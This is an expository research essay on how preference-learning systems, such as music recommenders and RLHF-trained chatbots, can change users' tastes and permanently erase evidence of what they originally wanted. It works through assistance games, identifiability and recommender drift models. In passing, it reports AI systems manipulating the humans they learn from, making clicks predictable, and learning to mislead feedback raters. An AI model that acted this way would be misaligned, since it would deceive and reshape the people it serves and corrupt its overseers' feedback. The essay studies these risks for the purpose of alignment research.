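# Changing people's preferences and the permanent loss of evidence about what they wanted

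## What a preference learner observes, and what it can lose

Many AI systems infer what people want from what they do. A music service counts plays, and a chatbot's developers collect ratings of its answers. A preference learner is a system that infers a person's wants from evidence like this and then acts on the result. What it offers also helps shape that person's later tastes, and this influence can sometimes destroy the evidence the system needed.

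Suppose an assistant picks music of two kinds, A and B, for a user who already prefers one of them, but the assistant does not know which. It could wait and see what the user plays unprompted, or it could start suggesting A straight away. Suggesting A turns a B-lover into an A-lover before the user has shown any sign of the earlier taste, and it leaves an A-lover unchanged. From then on, every user plays A, asks for A and rates A highly, and nothing in their behaviour distinguishes those who always preferred A from those who used to prefer B.

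A person's original preferences, written θ0, are what they wanted before the system began to influence them. Their current preferences, θt, are what they want at time t, after any influence. In the music case, the assistant can easily infer θt from the user's behaviour, but it can no longer determine θ0. Tastes also drift without an assistant, so "preference shift" here means any change from θ0 to θt, whatever its cause, and "influence" means only the difference the system makes.

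### How a system learns what someone wants

Most preference learners represent a person's wants as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers this rule from a record of the person's behaviour by looking for scores that would make their actions sensible. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should conclude that the person wants coffee. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the robot should not come to want coffee itself.

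Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related, usually that people act more or less optimally. Taken literally, this assumption can lead to absurd conclusions. In an example from *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), a machine that assumes perfect rationality and sees a chess player blunder might conclude that the player preferred to lose.

Chatbot developers rely heavily on comparisons, in which a person picks one of two outputs. The developers train a reward model to predict these picks. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) sets out the standard form of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method assumes that a person prefers the first of two sequences of events with probability σ(β(G1 − G2)), where G1 and G2 are the total rewards of the two sequences, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and β measures how reliably the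 person picks the sequence with the higher total. If the totals are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either sequence, and as the gap widens, the probability of picking the better one approaches 1. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a shortcut common in recommender systems, which is to treat the click or "like" itself as the reward.

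The assistance game combines learning and acting in a single model. A human and an assistant share a reward function, which is determined by a value θ. This value is drawn at random, and at the start only the human knows it. In each round both players act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the reward that θ assigns. Because both are rewarded according to what the human actually wants, the assistant has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it.

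Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes any two items, then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, and 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, so the robot should make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9. It should make only staples if the estimate is below 4/9, and both if the estimate is in between. A human with θ = 0.52 who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, and the robot would probably follow with 90 more, worth about 47. Making one of each instead gives the human 0.04 less reward at first but leads the robot to make the mixed batch, worth 50, so the human has a reason to teach the robot even though no rule requires it.

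Neither player in this game can change θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward parameters "static", and most later versions have kept them so. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the game up to roughly 10^400 possible reward parameters, but still draws one at the start and keeps it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) lets each player see only part of the world and also keeps θ static. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) does allow preferences to vary from round to round, but it requires the whole sequence to be settled before play begins, so the assistant cannot cause the changes.

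Work outside assistance games also assumes fixed preferences. Developers may adopt one set of values as a permanent target, or they may personalise a system and aim it at whatever it currently infers about the user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) counts both as ways of building in fixed preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the next value of θ depends on the present θ, the state of the world and the AI's action. Because the AI's action can affect θ, the music assistant's problem can arise.

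### Where the question came from

Two groups of researchers arrived at it from different directions. One was working on value learning, which tries to have machines learn their objectives from people. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) observed that an agent that learns its reward function from a human while already trying to maximise it can manipulate the learning by manipulating the human. In their example, a child who cannot decide between banking and medicine resolves to do whatever a parent says. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals it. But if the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask, and learns nothing by asking.

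The other group studied recommender systems. Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that algorithms that maximise clicks will learn to make people's clicks more predictable, rather than simply adjust to what people like. Kasirzadeh and Evans described the causal structure behind this worry. A user's hidden interests affect what the user clicks, and the system's recommendations affect the user's later interests. The system records the clicks but not the interests.

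Both groups were concerned mainly with whether a system would change people, and in which direction. Whether it has an incentive to do so is a separate question. The music case raises the narrower question of what anyone can still find out, after the change, about what people wanted before it.

### When two users look the same

Before it observes anything, the assistant assigns a probability to the user being an A-lover and a probability to the user being a B-lover. It revises these as it watches, and the revised probabilities are its posterior. How far an observation moves the posterior depends on how much more likely that observation is under one possibility than under the other. B-lovers are far more likely than A-lovers to put on B unprompted, so seeing a user do this moves the posterior towards B. Skipping a badly recorded song is equally likely for both, so it leaves the posterior unchanged.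 Once the suggestions have converted the B-lovers, everything a user does is equally likely under both possibilities, so the assistant's posterior about θ0 stays where it was at the moment of conversion, even after years of watching.

Timing therefore matters a good deal. If the assistant had spent the first week watching, its posterior would have settled before it suggested anything. A later conversion would still have changed the user, but the assistant would have lost no knowledge of θ0.

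Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough observations of the available kind would distinguish it from the alternatives, even if those collected so far do not. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender can't yet tell them apart, but articles on federal politics should start to separate them, because Alice is more likely to click. Their interests are not yet identified, but more data will help.

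Two reward functions may lead to exactly the same behaviour, and then no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains this by treating a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into observations. If f(R1) = f(R2), the source cannot distinguish R1 from R2. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for the reward functions that the data cannot rule out.

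A large feasible set can be harmless. The office-supplies robot makes 90 paperclips whether θ is 0.7 or 0.8, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them. Skalse and colleagues make the same point generally: ambiguity is a problem only if the remaining candidates lead to different actions. It is a problem for the music assistant if its task is to serve the user's original taste, because the right choice is A under one candidate and B under the other.

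The music assistant's case also differs from the setting that Skalse and colleagues analyse, where the source of data is fixed. A-lovers and B-lovers behaved differently until the assistant's suggestions made them behave alike. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, studies pairs of environments that an agent cannot tell apart through any observations or actions. For the assistant, a world with a lifelong A-lover and a world with a converted A-lover become such a pair on the day of the conversion.

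### Changed preference, corrupted report, lost evidence

It is easy to run these together, and each can occur without the others.

A preference can change while the evidence about the old one survives. Carroll and colleagues describe a user with health problems who tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and some time later asks it to order fast food. Her preferences may have changed, but the assistant still has a record of what she wanted at first. In another of their examples, an AI system can show a man conspiracy theories, which make him believe them and want more. If the system then does nothing, he immediately goes back to his earlier outlook, and his original preferences can be observed again.

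When a report is corrupted, the person still wants what they always wanted, but what they say or do misrepresents it. In experiments reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), changing the wording of the question shifted the preferences that people expressed. Ratings can also be wrong because the rater has been misled. Emmons and colleagues point to experiments in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead the humans giving it. These faults are serious, but asking a better question or showing the rater what really happened may repair them, because the preference still exists.

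People's behaviour can also change because they are learning what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a film viewer who tries a range of genres before discovering a love of thrillers. In their model, the viewer's reward function stays the same throughout, and only the viewer's knowledge of it improves. A system that treated each new genre as a new preference would wrongly infer that the viewer's preferences had changed.

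Whether evidence is lost depends on which observations remain possible. For example, a user who loved A all along has not changed, and every report they give is accurate. The assistant still cannot establish that they loved A originally, because a converted B-lover would look the same. It has therefore lost this evidence about everyone, including the people it never influenced.

A more basic objection is that there may have been no original preference to lose. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often construct their preferences on the spot. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when a doctor describes it by survival rates than by death rates, and the preferences they express vary with whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. On this view, asking people what they prefer shapes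 their answer, and it becomes harder to distinguish a corrupted report from a changed preference. The objection applies more to vague tastes than to settled ones, since the same review notes that choosing changes preferences mostly when they were weak or uncertain at the outset. The B-lover in the music case is stipulated to have a definite taste, and it makes most sense to talk of losing θ0 for people like that.

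### Two kinds of trap

In reinforcement learning theory, a trap is usually a physical situation in which even an agent that knows everything relevant cannot reach good outcomes. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example. An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to another state and earns 0 forever, whatever it does. In a second possible world the roles of the two actions are swapped, and an agent that does not know which world it is in has no safe way to find out. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

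Kosoy's trapped agent would still earn 0 even if it had a complete and correct account of its world. After the conversion, the music assistant could use the information that this user used to love B, because B is still in the catalogue and an assistant whose task is to serve θ0 could play it. Whether it should do so for someone who now loves A is a separate question. But nobody tells the assistant about the earlier preference, and it can do nothing to find out. It is in an epistemic trap, a situation reached by the learner's own action, after which no policy can yield the observations needed to settle a question that matters. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) uses the phrase differently, for a robot that cannot work out where it is without knowing how it moves, or how it moves without knowing where it is. That robot can escape by gathering information.

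The difference also appears when an agent is judged only on how well it does from its present state onwards, a lenient convention that Plaut and colleagues criticise. An agent in Kosoy's trap passes this test because every action open to it is equally worthless. The music assistant can fail it, because if the user was a B-lover and the assistant keeps playing A, an assistant that knew this would serve θ0 better from the same state.

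All this holds only if nothing the user says or does after the conversion depends on which taste they started with. If a converted B-lover remembers the old taste and says so when asked, the assistant can still learn what it was.

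## When a change of preference erases the evidence of it

Once the music assistant has converted every B-lover, it has no evidence left to learn from. Most changes of preference are less thorough and leave some trace of the earlier preference, so this section states exactly when no trace remains.

### The condition for permanent loss

Let h stand for everything the assistant has done and seen so far. An original preference is still possible after h if the posterior gives it a probability above zero. A policy is any rule for choosing future actions in the light of what happens. The loss of evidence about θ0 is permanent if, under every policy, every sequence of future observations is equally likely whichever of the still-possible original preferences was true:

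P(observations | h, policy, θ0 = a) = P(observations | h, policy, θ0 = b), for all still-possible a and b.

New observations multiply the odds between a and b by the ratio of these two probabilities, which here is always 1. With more than two possible tastes, the probabilities can be equal for some pairs and different for others. An assistant might still be able to learn that a user once liked jazz, but not which kind.

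"Every policy" is a demanding condition because it includes asking the user, waiting for months, offering something new and trying to reverse the influence. If any of these would turn out even slightly differently for users who have always loved A than for users who were converted to it, some evidence remains. A record of the old preference in another company's database also counts as a possible future observation, and so does the user's own memory, if it survives.

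An epistemic trap requires two more things. One is that the distinction matters for action. Suppose that each user values one kind of music, A or B, at 1 and the other at 0, and that everyone values a third kind, C, at 0.7. An assistant that cannot tell A-lovers from B-lovers can play C and be sure of 0.7. Without C, it can guarantee at most an average of 0.5, by mixing A and B equally. Knowing the user's taste would give it 1, so its ignorance lowers what it can guarantee by 0.3 with C in the catalogue and by 0.5 without. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* likewise measures how much ambiguity lowers performance, and chooses whatever does best in the worst remaining case.

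The other requirement is that an earlier action could have settled the question. If the app had to open with a song, and any first song converted whoever heard it, the assistant could never have learned θ0. The evidence would be equally lost, but the app's design would be at fault rather than the assistant's choice.

Computer security research studies a similar condition. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (2026) surveys systems that move between states while an intruder watches part of what happens. Such a system has "initial-state opacity" if the intruder can never be sure that it started in a secret state. Permanent loss is a stricter condition, because it requires that watching does not help at all, while opacity rules out only certainty. For example, a user who sometimes plays the kind of music they like less, for a change, never proves which kind they prefer. They would count as opaque,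 even though an assistant that watched for long enough could become arbitrarily close to certain of their preference.

A learner can also get stuck while the evidence is still available. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) studies how many steps agents need to resolve their uncertainty about which environment they are in. In one of its examples, every policy resolves this uncertainty quickly. But an agent that groups similar beliefs together to save effort may never resolve it, because each observation is too weak to move it from one group to the next. This agent needs to distinguish its beliefs more finely, which would not help the music assistant.

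### The A/B case in numbers

Suppose half of all users start as A-lovers and half as B-lovers, and the assistant knows this. Whenever users choose freely, they pick the kind they currently prefer with probability 0.8, so a choice of A is four times as likely from an A-lover as from a B-lover. If a user chooses A three times in a row before any influence, the odds that the user is an A-lover are multiplied by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the probability rises from 1/2 to 64/65, or about 98.5%.

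Now suppose that the assistant converts everyone to A before it starts watching. Original A-lovers and original B-lovers then both choose A with probability 0.8. Each choice of A multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8 and each choice of B by 0.2/0.2, so the posterior stays at 1/2 however many choices the assistant observes.

If the assistant watches first and converts everyone afterwards, it keeps what it has learned. One free choice lets it guess θ0 correctly for 80% of users. Using the majority of three choices raises this to 89.6%, and using the majority of five raises it to 94.2%.

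Influence may also work on most people but not all. Suppose B-lovers convert with probability 0.9, while A-lovers stay as they are. Unlimited later choices will show exactly what each user now prefers but nothing more, because the choices depend on θ0 only through θt. Out of every 100 users, 5 still love B and must have started that way. The other 95 love A, including 50 original A-lovers and 45 converts. The assistant's best guess is that each of the 95 originally loved A, which is right with probability 50/95, or 10/19. Counting the 5 who still love B, it guesses correctly for 55 users in 100. Unlimited data collected after this influence is much less useful for inferring original preferences than a single choice observed before it.

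A more drastic change can destroy less evidence. Suppose every A-lover becomes a B-lover and vice versa, and the assistant knows this. If a user then chooses A three times, the probability that they originally loved B is 64/65. The assistant only has to reverse its inference. But if a fair coin decides whether each user's taste is swapped, and the assistant never sees the result, a user's current taste is independent of their original taste, so their choices no longer provide evidence of it.

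| What happens before the assistant starts watching | Correct guesses about θ0 after one choice | After unlimited choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 100% |
| Everyone becomes an A-lover | 50% | 50% |
| B-lovers become A-lovers with probability 0.9 | 53% | 55% |
| A-lovers and B-lovers swap, and the assistant knows it | 80% | 100% |
| A hidden coin decides whether each user swaps | 50% | 50% |

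How much preferences shift is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence is lost. The assistant loses no evidence in a known swap, even though every user's preference changes, but it loses all of it in full conversion, which changes only half of the users. The loss depends on whether someone who knows the current preference and the rule by which it changed can work out the original. Merging prevents this because two different original preferences end up the same, and random change prevents it if nobody records the changes.

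Two users' preferences can start to merge because a recommender system has too little data to tell the users apart. In simulations in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), one user visited too rarely for the algorithm to distinguish them from another user with similar attributes. The algorithm gave both similar recommendations, and their long-term preferences ended up similar. When the simulation changed how often users arrived, the algorithm learned to tell the two apart and gave them different recommendations, and their preferences ended up different. In the first run, the recommendations had helped make the two users alike, so their later behaviour would have seemed to confirm that the algorithm was right to treat them that way.

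### What the population still shows

Partial conversion hides individuals' past preferences much better than it hides the population's. Suppose the assistant does not know that 4,000 of 10,000 users started as B-lovers. After B-lovers convert with probability 0.9, about 400 still love B, which is 4% of all users. Anyone who knows the conversion rate can divide 4% by 0.1, the share who don't convert, and recover the original 40%.

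This division multiplies the sampling error by ten. Chance typically shifts the number of remaining B-lovers by about 20, or 0.2 percentage points, which shifts the estimate of the original share by 2 points. Assuming the wrong conversion rate can cause a larger error. If the true rate was 0.92, only 320 B-lovers remain, and assuming 0.9 gives an original share of 32%. If everyone converted, no B-lovers remain whatever the original share was, so their number can't be used to estimate it.

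Even knowing that exactly 40% of users originally loved B would not identify the converts. The users who now love A are 6,000 original A-lovers and 3,600 converts, so each has a 37.5% chance of having started with B. The original share might be all a music service needs to decide how much B to license, but it is little help to an assistant choosing the next song for one listener according to their original taste.

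A population can also look unchanged while its members lose their original opinions. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) models each person's next opinion as a weighted average of their initial opinion (with weight α), their current opinion (with weight β) and the latest recommendation (with the remaining weight). In one version, the recommender picks something at random for each user and repeats it forever. The user's opinion settles at a weighted average of their initial opinion, with weight α/(1 − β), and the recommendation. As α approaches zero, the initial opinion's influence disappears and the user's final opinion approaches the recommendation.

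Suppose the recommendations follow the same bell curve as the initial opinions, with variance σ². The final opinions then follow that curve too, so surveys before and after would show no change. Yet the average squared change in an individual's opinion is 2σ², as large as if everyone had exchanged opinions with a stranger.

In the same model, whether the initial opinion can be recovered depends on α. With the weights in Lanzetti and colleagues' illustration, α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, the initial opinion permanently keeps one third of the weight. Someone who knows the repeated recommendation and the final opinion can recover the initial one as three times the final opinion minus twice the recommendation. So if people keep some permanent attachment to their first opinion, repeated influence never fully erases it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds friends who influence one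 another. Each person's opinion is still a weighted average of everyone's innate opinions and the common recommendation, so recovering one person's starting point may require information about the people around them.

### Gradual loss under repeated recommendations

Few people change their taste in a single step. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a slower process in which people drift towards what they like and away from what they dislike. A user is a vector p of length 1, whose components might stand for an interest in various genres, and each item is a vector q of length 1. The user's rating of an item is the inner product p·q, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. After the system recommends q, the user's vector becomes

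p + η(p·q)q,

rescaled to length 1. The number η sets how strongly each recommendation acts. A positive rating pulls the user towards the item and a negative one pushes the user away.

Suppose that the system recommends the same item over and over. Split the user's vector into a part along q, of length cos φ, and a part perpendicular to q, of length sin φ, where φ is the angle between user and item. The update multiplies the part along q by 1 + η and leaves the perpendicular part alone. Rescaling changes both in the same proportion. The ratio of the perpendicular part to the part along q is the tangent of φ, so each recommendation divides the tangent by 1 + η:

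tan φt = tan φ0 / (1 + η)^t.

(The statement of this result in the paper prints an exponent that makes convergence half as fast, but the recursion in the proof gives the formula above.)

A user at 30 degrees from the item likes it a good deal and rates it 0.87, while a user at 80 degrees barely cares for it and rates it 0.17. With η = 0.1, fifty recommendations divide the tangents of both angles by about 117, leaving the users at 0.3 and 2.8 degrees. Their ratings now differ by about 0.001. The second user's rating passes 0.99 after 39 recommendations, after which the system appears to have chosen well from the start.

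If ratings contain random noise, the number needed to tell two users apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between their ratings. If we ignore that each rating also moves the user, a system would now need about 360,000 times as many ratings of the repeated item to distinguish these two users as it would have needed at the start. With an item at right angles to the repeated one, it would need only about 125 times as many, because the users' ratings of that item still differ by about 0.04. A system that collects ratings only of the repeated item can therefore treat the users as identical when far fewer ratings of another item would reveal the difference.

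Users who start more than 90 degrees from the item move to the opposite pole. When the system gives each user the item closest to their taste, everyone near an item drifts towards it, and Dean and Morgenstern call the resulting loss of variety "mode collapse". They also prove that if a recommender keeps repeating an item the user likes at least slightly, its total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. A recommender judged only on ratings therefore needs only information about which side of the item's 90-degree dividing line each user is on.

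In the model as it stands, this loss can be reversed. Suppose taste has only two dimensions, and after recommending q 50 times, the system recommends the perpendicular item 50 times. Each of these later recommendations multiplies the perpendicular part by 1 + η and leaves the part along q unchanged, so it multiplies the tangent by 1 + η, which exactly undoes one recommendation of q. The two users return to exactly 30 and 80 degrees. With more dimensions, the system has to recommend one item for each perpendicular direction, all equally often.

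If users become less impressionable, the change can still be undone, but it takes longer. In another version of the model, the effect of a recommendation decreases over time, as 1/(t + 1) in the simplest case. Fifty recommendations then divide the tangent by 51, but because later ones have less effect, restoring it takes 2,550 recommendations of the perpendicular item.

Recommending the perpendicular item can restore the original difference between two users because they never become exactly the same in any finite number of steps. They get closer and closer, but a system with perfect measurements can still tell them apart. For the loss to be permanent, something has to close the remaining gap or scramble it, and small random changes in taste are enough to scramble it. Suppose the user who started at 30 degrees is at 0.3 after 50 recommendations, and a conversation with a friend then moves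 them one degree, to 1.3. Fifty recommendations of the perpendicular item would now take this user to about 69 degrees instead of back to 30, because the procedure that restores the original difference also magnifies every random change since.

Noise that affects only the ratings is less serious. If preferences follow the rule exactly, the system can return users to their starting preferences, collect more ratings and repeat the cycle until the noise averages out. Random changes in the preferences themselves do not average out this way.

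*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) uses a simpler model with a single opinion x between 0 and 1. Each recommendation r moves the opinion to (1 − α)x + αr, where α now measures the pull of the recommendation. If the system always shows extreme content on the user's own side of 0.5, everyone who starts above 0.5 approaches 1 and everyone who starts below it approaches 0. In the limit, a user's opinion reveals only which side they started on, so users who started at 0.55 and 0.95 become indistinguishable.

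De Pasquale and colleagues also simulate a remedy in which the system sometimes recommends content at random. Opinions then fluctuate at intermediate values and the groups polarise less. But diverse recommendations can keep people moderate without preserving evidence of how moderate they were originally. Whatever the system recommends, the starting opinion's own weight in the current one is multiplied by 1 − α at every step. With α = 0.1, that weight falls to about 0.5% after 50 steps.

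### Inferring a starting point from reactions that move it

To learn a user's original preference vector, p0, a system has to recommend something and observe the user's rating. But the recommendation changes the user's preferences, so the second rating reflects a slightly different vector. Dean and Morgenstern's method for keeping preferences stationary takes p0 as an input, so they ask when a series of such ratings is enough to determine it.

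In their analysis, the recommended items must span the space, meaning that together they cover every dimension of taste. The strength of each recommendation's effect on preferences must also be known, and the ratings must be free of noise. Under these conditions, the ratings distinguish p0 from every other starting point in its neighbourhood.

In a two-dimensional example, a user 30 degrees from the first item rates it 0.87. A user 30 degrees away on the other side would give the same rating, so the system can't yet tell them apart. The recommendation also moves the user to 27.7 degrees. The system then recommends the perpendicular item and gets a rating of 0.46, where the other user would have given −0.46. Because the system knows that η is 0.1, it can multiply the tangent of 27.7 degrees by 1.1 to recover the original 30 degrees. If it assumed the user had not changed between ratings, it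 would estimate 28.2 degrees. The error is small after one recommendation but would grow over a long series.

The theorem covers only nearby alternatives, but without noise the equations also rule out a quite different user having produced the same ratings. A rating y determines the length of the user's vector just before rescaling, which is the square root of 1 + (2η + η²)y², so the system can undo each rescaling in turn. This leaves a set of linear equations for p0, which have exactly one solution if the items span the space.

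A system that always recommends the same item never meets the spanning condition. It learns only the user's angle to that item, not the direction of the rest of their taste. But it is not in a trap as long as it is free to recommend something else, because the condition for permanent loss depends on every policy, not just the one in use.

Control engineers call a system observable if they can work out its hidden state from its inputs and outputs. Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*, explain that in bilinear systems, where input and state multiply each other, observability can depend on the choice of inputs. One of their examples is a user with changing preferences who rates recommended items. Each rating is a product of the item and the user's current taste, so a poor series of recommendations can leave part of that taste unmeasured.

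Dean and Morgenstern leave the case of noisy ratings to future work. In *Finite Sample Identification of Partially Observed Bilinear Dynamical Systems*, Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2025) study a related problem and bound the error in learning the rules of a bilinear system from one noisy record of inputs and outputs. Their bounds assume that the system is stable, meaning here that the effect of the starting state dies away. This is convenient for learning how recommendations change people in general, but it also means that later data contain less and less information about a particular person's initial preferences.

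### Were the original preferences ever identifiable?

Every calculation so far depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour, such as the 0.8 in the music case. A critic may object that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without such assumptions, and that because the assumptions are arbitrary, influence destroys nothing anyone could have known.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both parts. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who always plays A may love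 A and choose well, love B and choose badly, or want nothing and play A out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual response in science, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Some of the shortest descriptions are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. In another, the person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing. Reversing both parts of a sensible description also adds almost nothing to its length, and the result is a person who hates everything they seem to love and is perfectly bad at getting what they want.

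In the music case, suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that users pick their favourite kind with probability 0.8 or with probability 0.2. Three choices of A are then just as likely from a B-lover who chooses badly as from an A-lover who chooses well, so the posterior probability that the user prefers A stays at 1/2, even though nobody has influenced the user.

Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this ambiguity from one that more observation can resolve. Sometimes two reward functions produce the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another, and an observer who sees enough environments can tell them apart. But an observer who knows nothing about the planner cannot tell a reward function from its opposite, however many environments they see. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs, not drawn from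 observation, about what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake. They add that people agree fairly often about what others want, and so must already share some of these assumptions.

How much anyone can then learn depends on assumptions about how people choose. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares the standard RLHF model, in which people tend to pick the sequence with the higher total reward, with one in which they tend to pick the sequence that contains the better decisions. Unlimited choices always identify a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one if people choose by the quality of decisions, but may not if they choose by total reward. For example, if every step has a reward of −1 until a goal is reached, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it have the same total.

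Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer about people who are still finding out what they like. They first model such a person as a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best possible choice goes to zero over time. An observer can identify this person's favourite option by predicting that they will do what they did last time, but cannot recover the rest of their preferences. Someone who always orders the same dish may love only that dish or like everything on the menu equally, and in either case they have no regret. For any method the observer uses, there is a no-regret learner for whom the method's error about the full reward function never shrinks.

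In the other model, a person picks better options more often but never stops picking worse ones. The probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the person's current estimate of its reward. As they learn, R approaches the true reward. The observer counts how often they pick each option and takes logarithms. If someone picks A 80% of the time and B 20%, the reward of A exceeds that of B by (log 4)/β. As long as the person has tried every option and the observer knows β, the observer's estimate approaches the full reward function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. This works because the person sometimes picks worse options, and how often they do so shows how much worse those options are.

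Counting choices fails if the true reward function changes. Suppose a B-lover makes 100 choices, is converted to an A-lover, and makes 900 more. On average they pick A 20 times before the conversion and 720 times after it, or 74% overall, so the count suggests they were an A-lover all along. When a person is learning, an observer should give more weight to later behaviour. But to estimate θ0, the observer should give more weight to earlier behaviour, because influence may have changed what came later. A new user of a music service is often both learning and being influenced, so their early choices are unreliable evidence of θ0 and their later ones may reflect changed preferences.

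The critic's conclusion still does not follow. If users match their taste with probability 0.8, unlimited free choices identify θ0 for everyone, but unlimited choices made after full conversion identify it for nobody. The assumptions are the same in both cases, so the influence accounts for the whole difference. An observer with no idea whether people choose well or badly learns nothing in either case, so influence does no further damage. But that observer cannot infer θt either, or learn any preferences from behaviour. Anyone who thinks that recommender systems or chatbots learn something about what people want has already accepted assumptions under which influence causes this loss.

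The critic is right that our assumptions about a person limit how much evidence of their preferences can be lost. If we can safely assume only that the person is a no-regret learner, their behaviour never showed how they ranked the options below their favourite, so influence that rearranged those options wouldn't destroy any behavioural evidence.

Influence can also remove raw behaviour, and that loss does not depend on how anyone interprets the behaviour. Before the conversion, some users mostly play A and others mostly play B. An observer who doesn't know what this difference means could still record it and interpret it later, when someone has a better theory of how people choose. After the conversion everybody mostly plays A, so behaviour recorded from then on no longer contains the difference that a better theory could explain.

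To model manipulation, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can either leave a person alone or override their behaviour. They suggest that an observer can recognise an override because the person starts to act badly by the standard of their own reward function. But the behaviour fits equally well with the person being perfectly rational and having a new reward function, so the observer still needs a normative assumption to choose between the two descriptions. In the formalism, the observer at least knows what the person would do in every situation, including the one in which the agent leaves them alone. A real system that overrides someone before observing them can observe only what they do afterwards.

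## Whether a preference learner protects its own evidence

If the music assistant's task is to serve the user's original taste, changing that taste before learning what it was lowers the assistant's expected reward, because the assistant does better when it knows the original taste. A preference learner might therefore protect its evidence without anyone telling it to.

### Why losing evidence is costly

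Good proved in 1967 that evidence which costs nothing cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility, a theorem that *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls a cornerstone of decision theory. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a version for an agent that is unsure of its reward function R. Write V(π, R) for the total reward that policy π earns under R. An agent that has to choose a policy before learning R can expect at most

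max over π of E[V(π, R)],

because one policy has to serve for every R. An agent that learns R first can expect

E[max over π of V(π, R)].

An agent's expected score is at least as high if it learns the person's preferences before choosing a policy, since it could always ignore what it learned and follow the same policy it would have chosen otherwise. For a music assistant facing two equally likely tastes, the expected score is 1/2 point per song without learning which taste the listener has, and 1 point per song with it.

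*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this reasoning to a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let a human decide. Suppose the plan is worth either 1 or −1 to the human, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. Carrying it out is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. Letting the human decide is worth 1/2, because the human stops the plan whenever it is harmful. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar calculation to decide when an assistant should ask a question. It compares the value of acting now with the expected value of acting on the user's answer, minus a penalty for asking.

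Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to showing that a learner would leave its evidence intact. Their "direct learning" agent, like the assistant in an assistance game, tries to satisfy a fixed reward function and treats what the user says and does as data about it. They assume that these data affect the world only through the agent's actions, are informative only about the reward function, and earn no reward themselves. Under these assumptions, the agent's only possible motive for influencing the data is to make them more informative.

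This rules out converting users in order to avoid an unwelcome answer, but not converting them as a side effect. An assistant might suggest A only because A yields high reward today, and the suggestion would still erase the evidence. Everitt and colleagues leave side effects to future work.

### How large a gain would outweigh the loss

Good's theorem assumes that the agent's acts do not change the state it is uncertain about. This assumption holds for an assistant that serves θ0, because θ0 is in the past. But the theorem covers only evidence that the agent can have without giving anything up, and keeping evidence can require a sacrifice.

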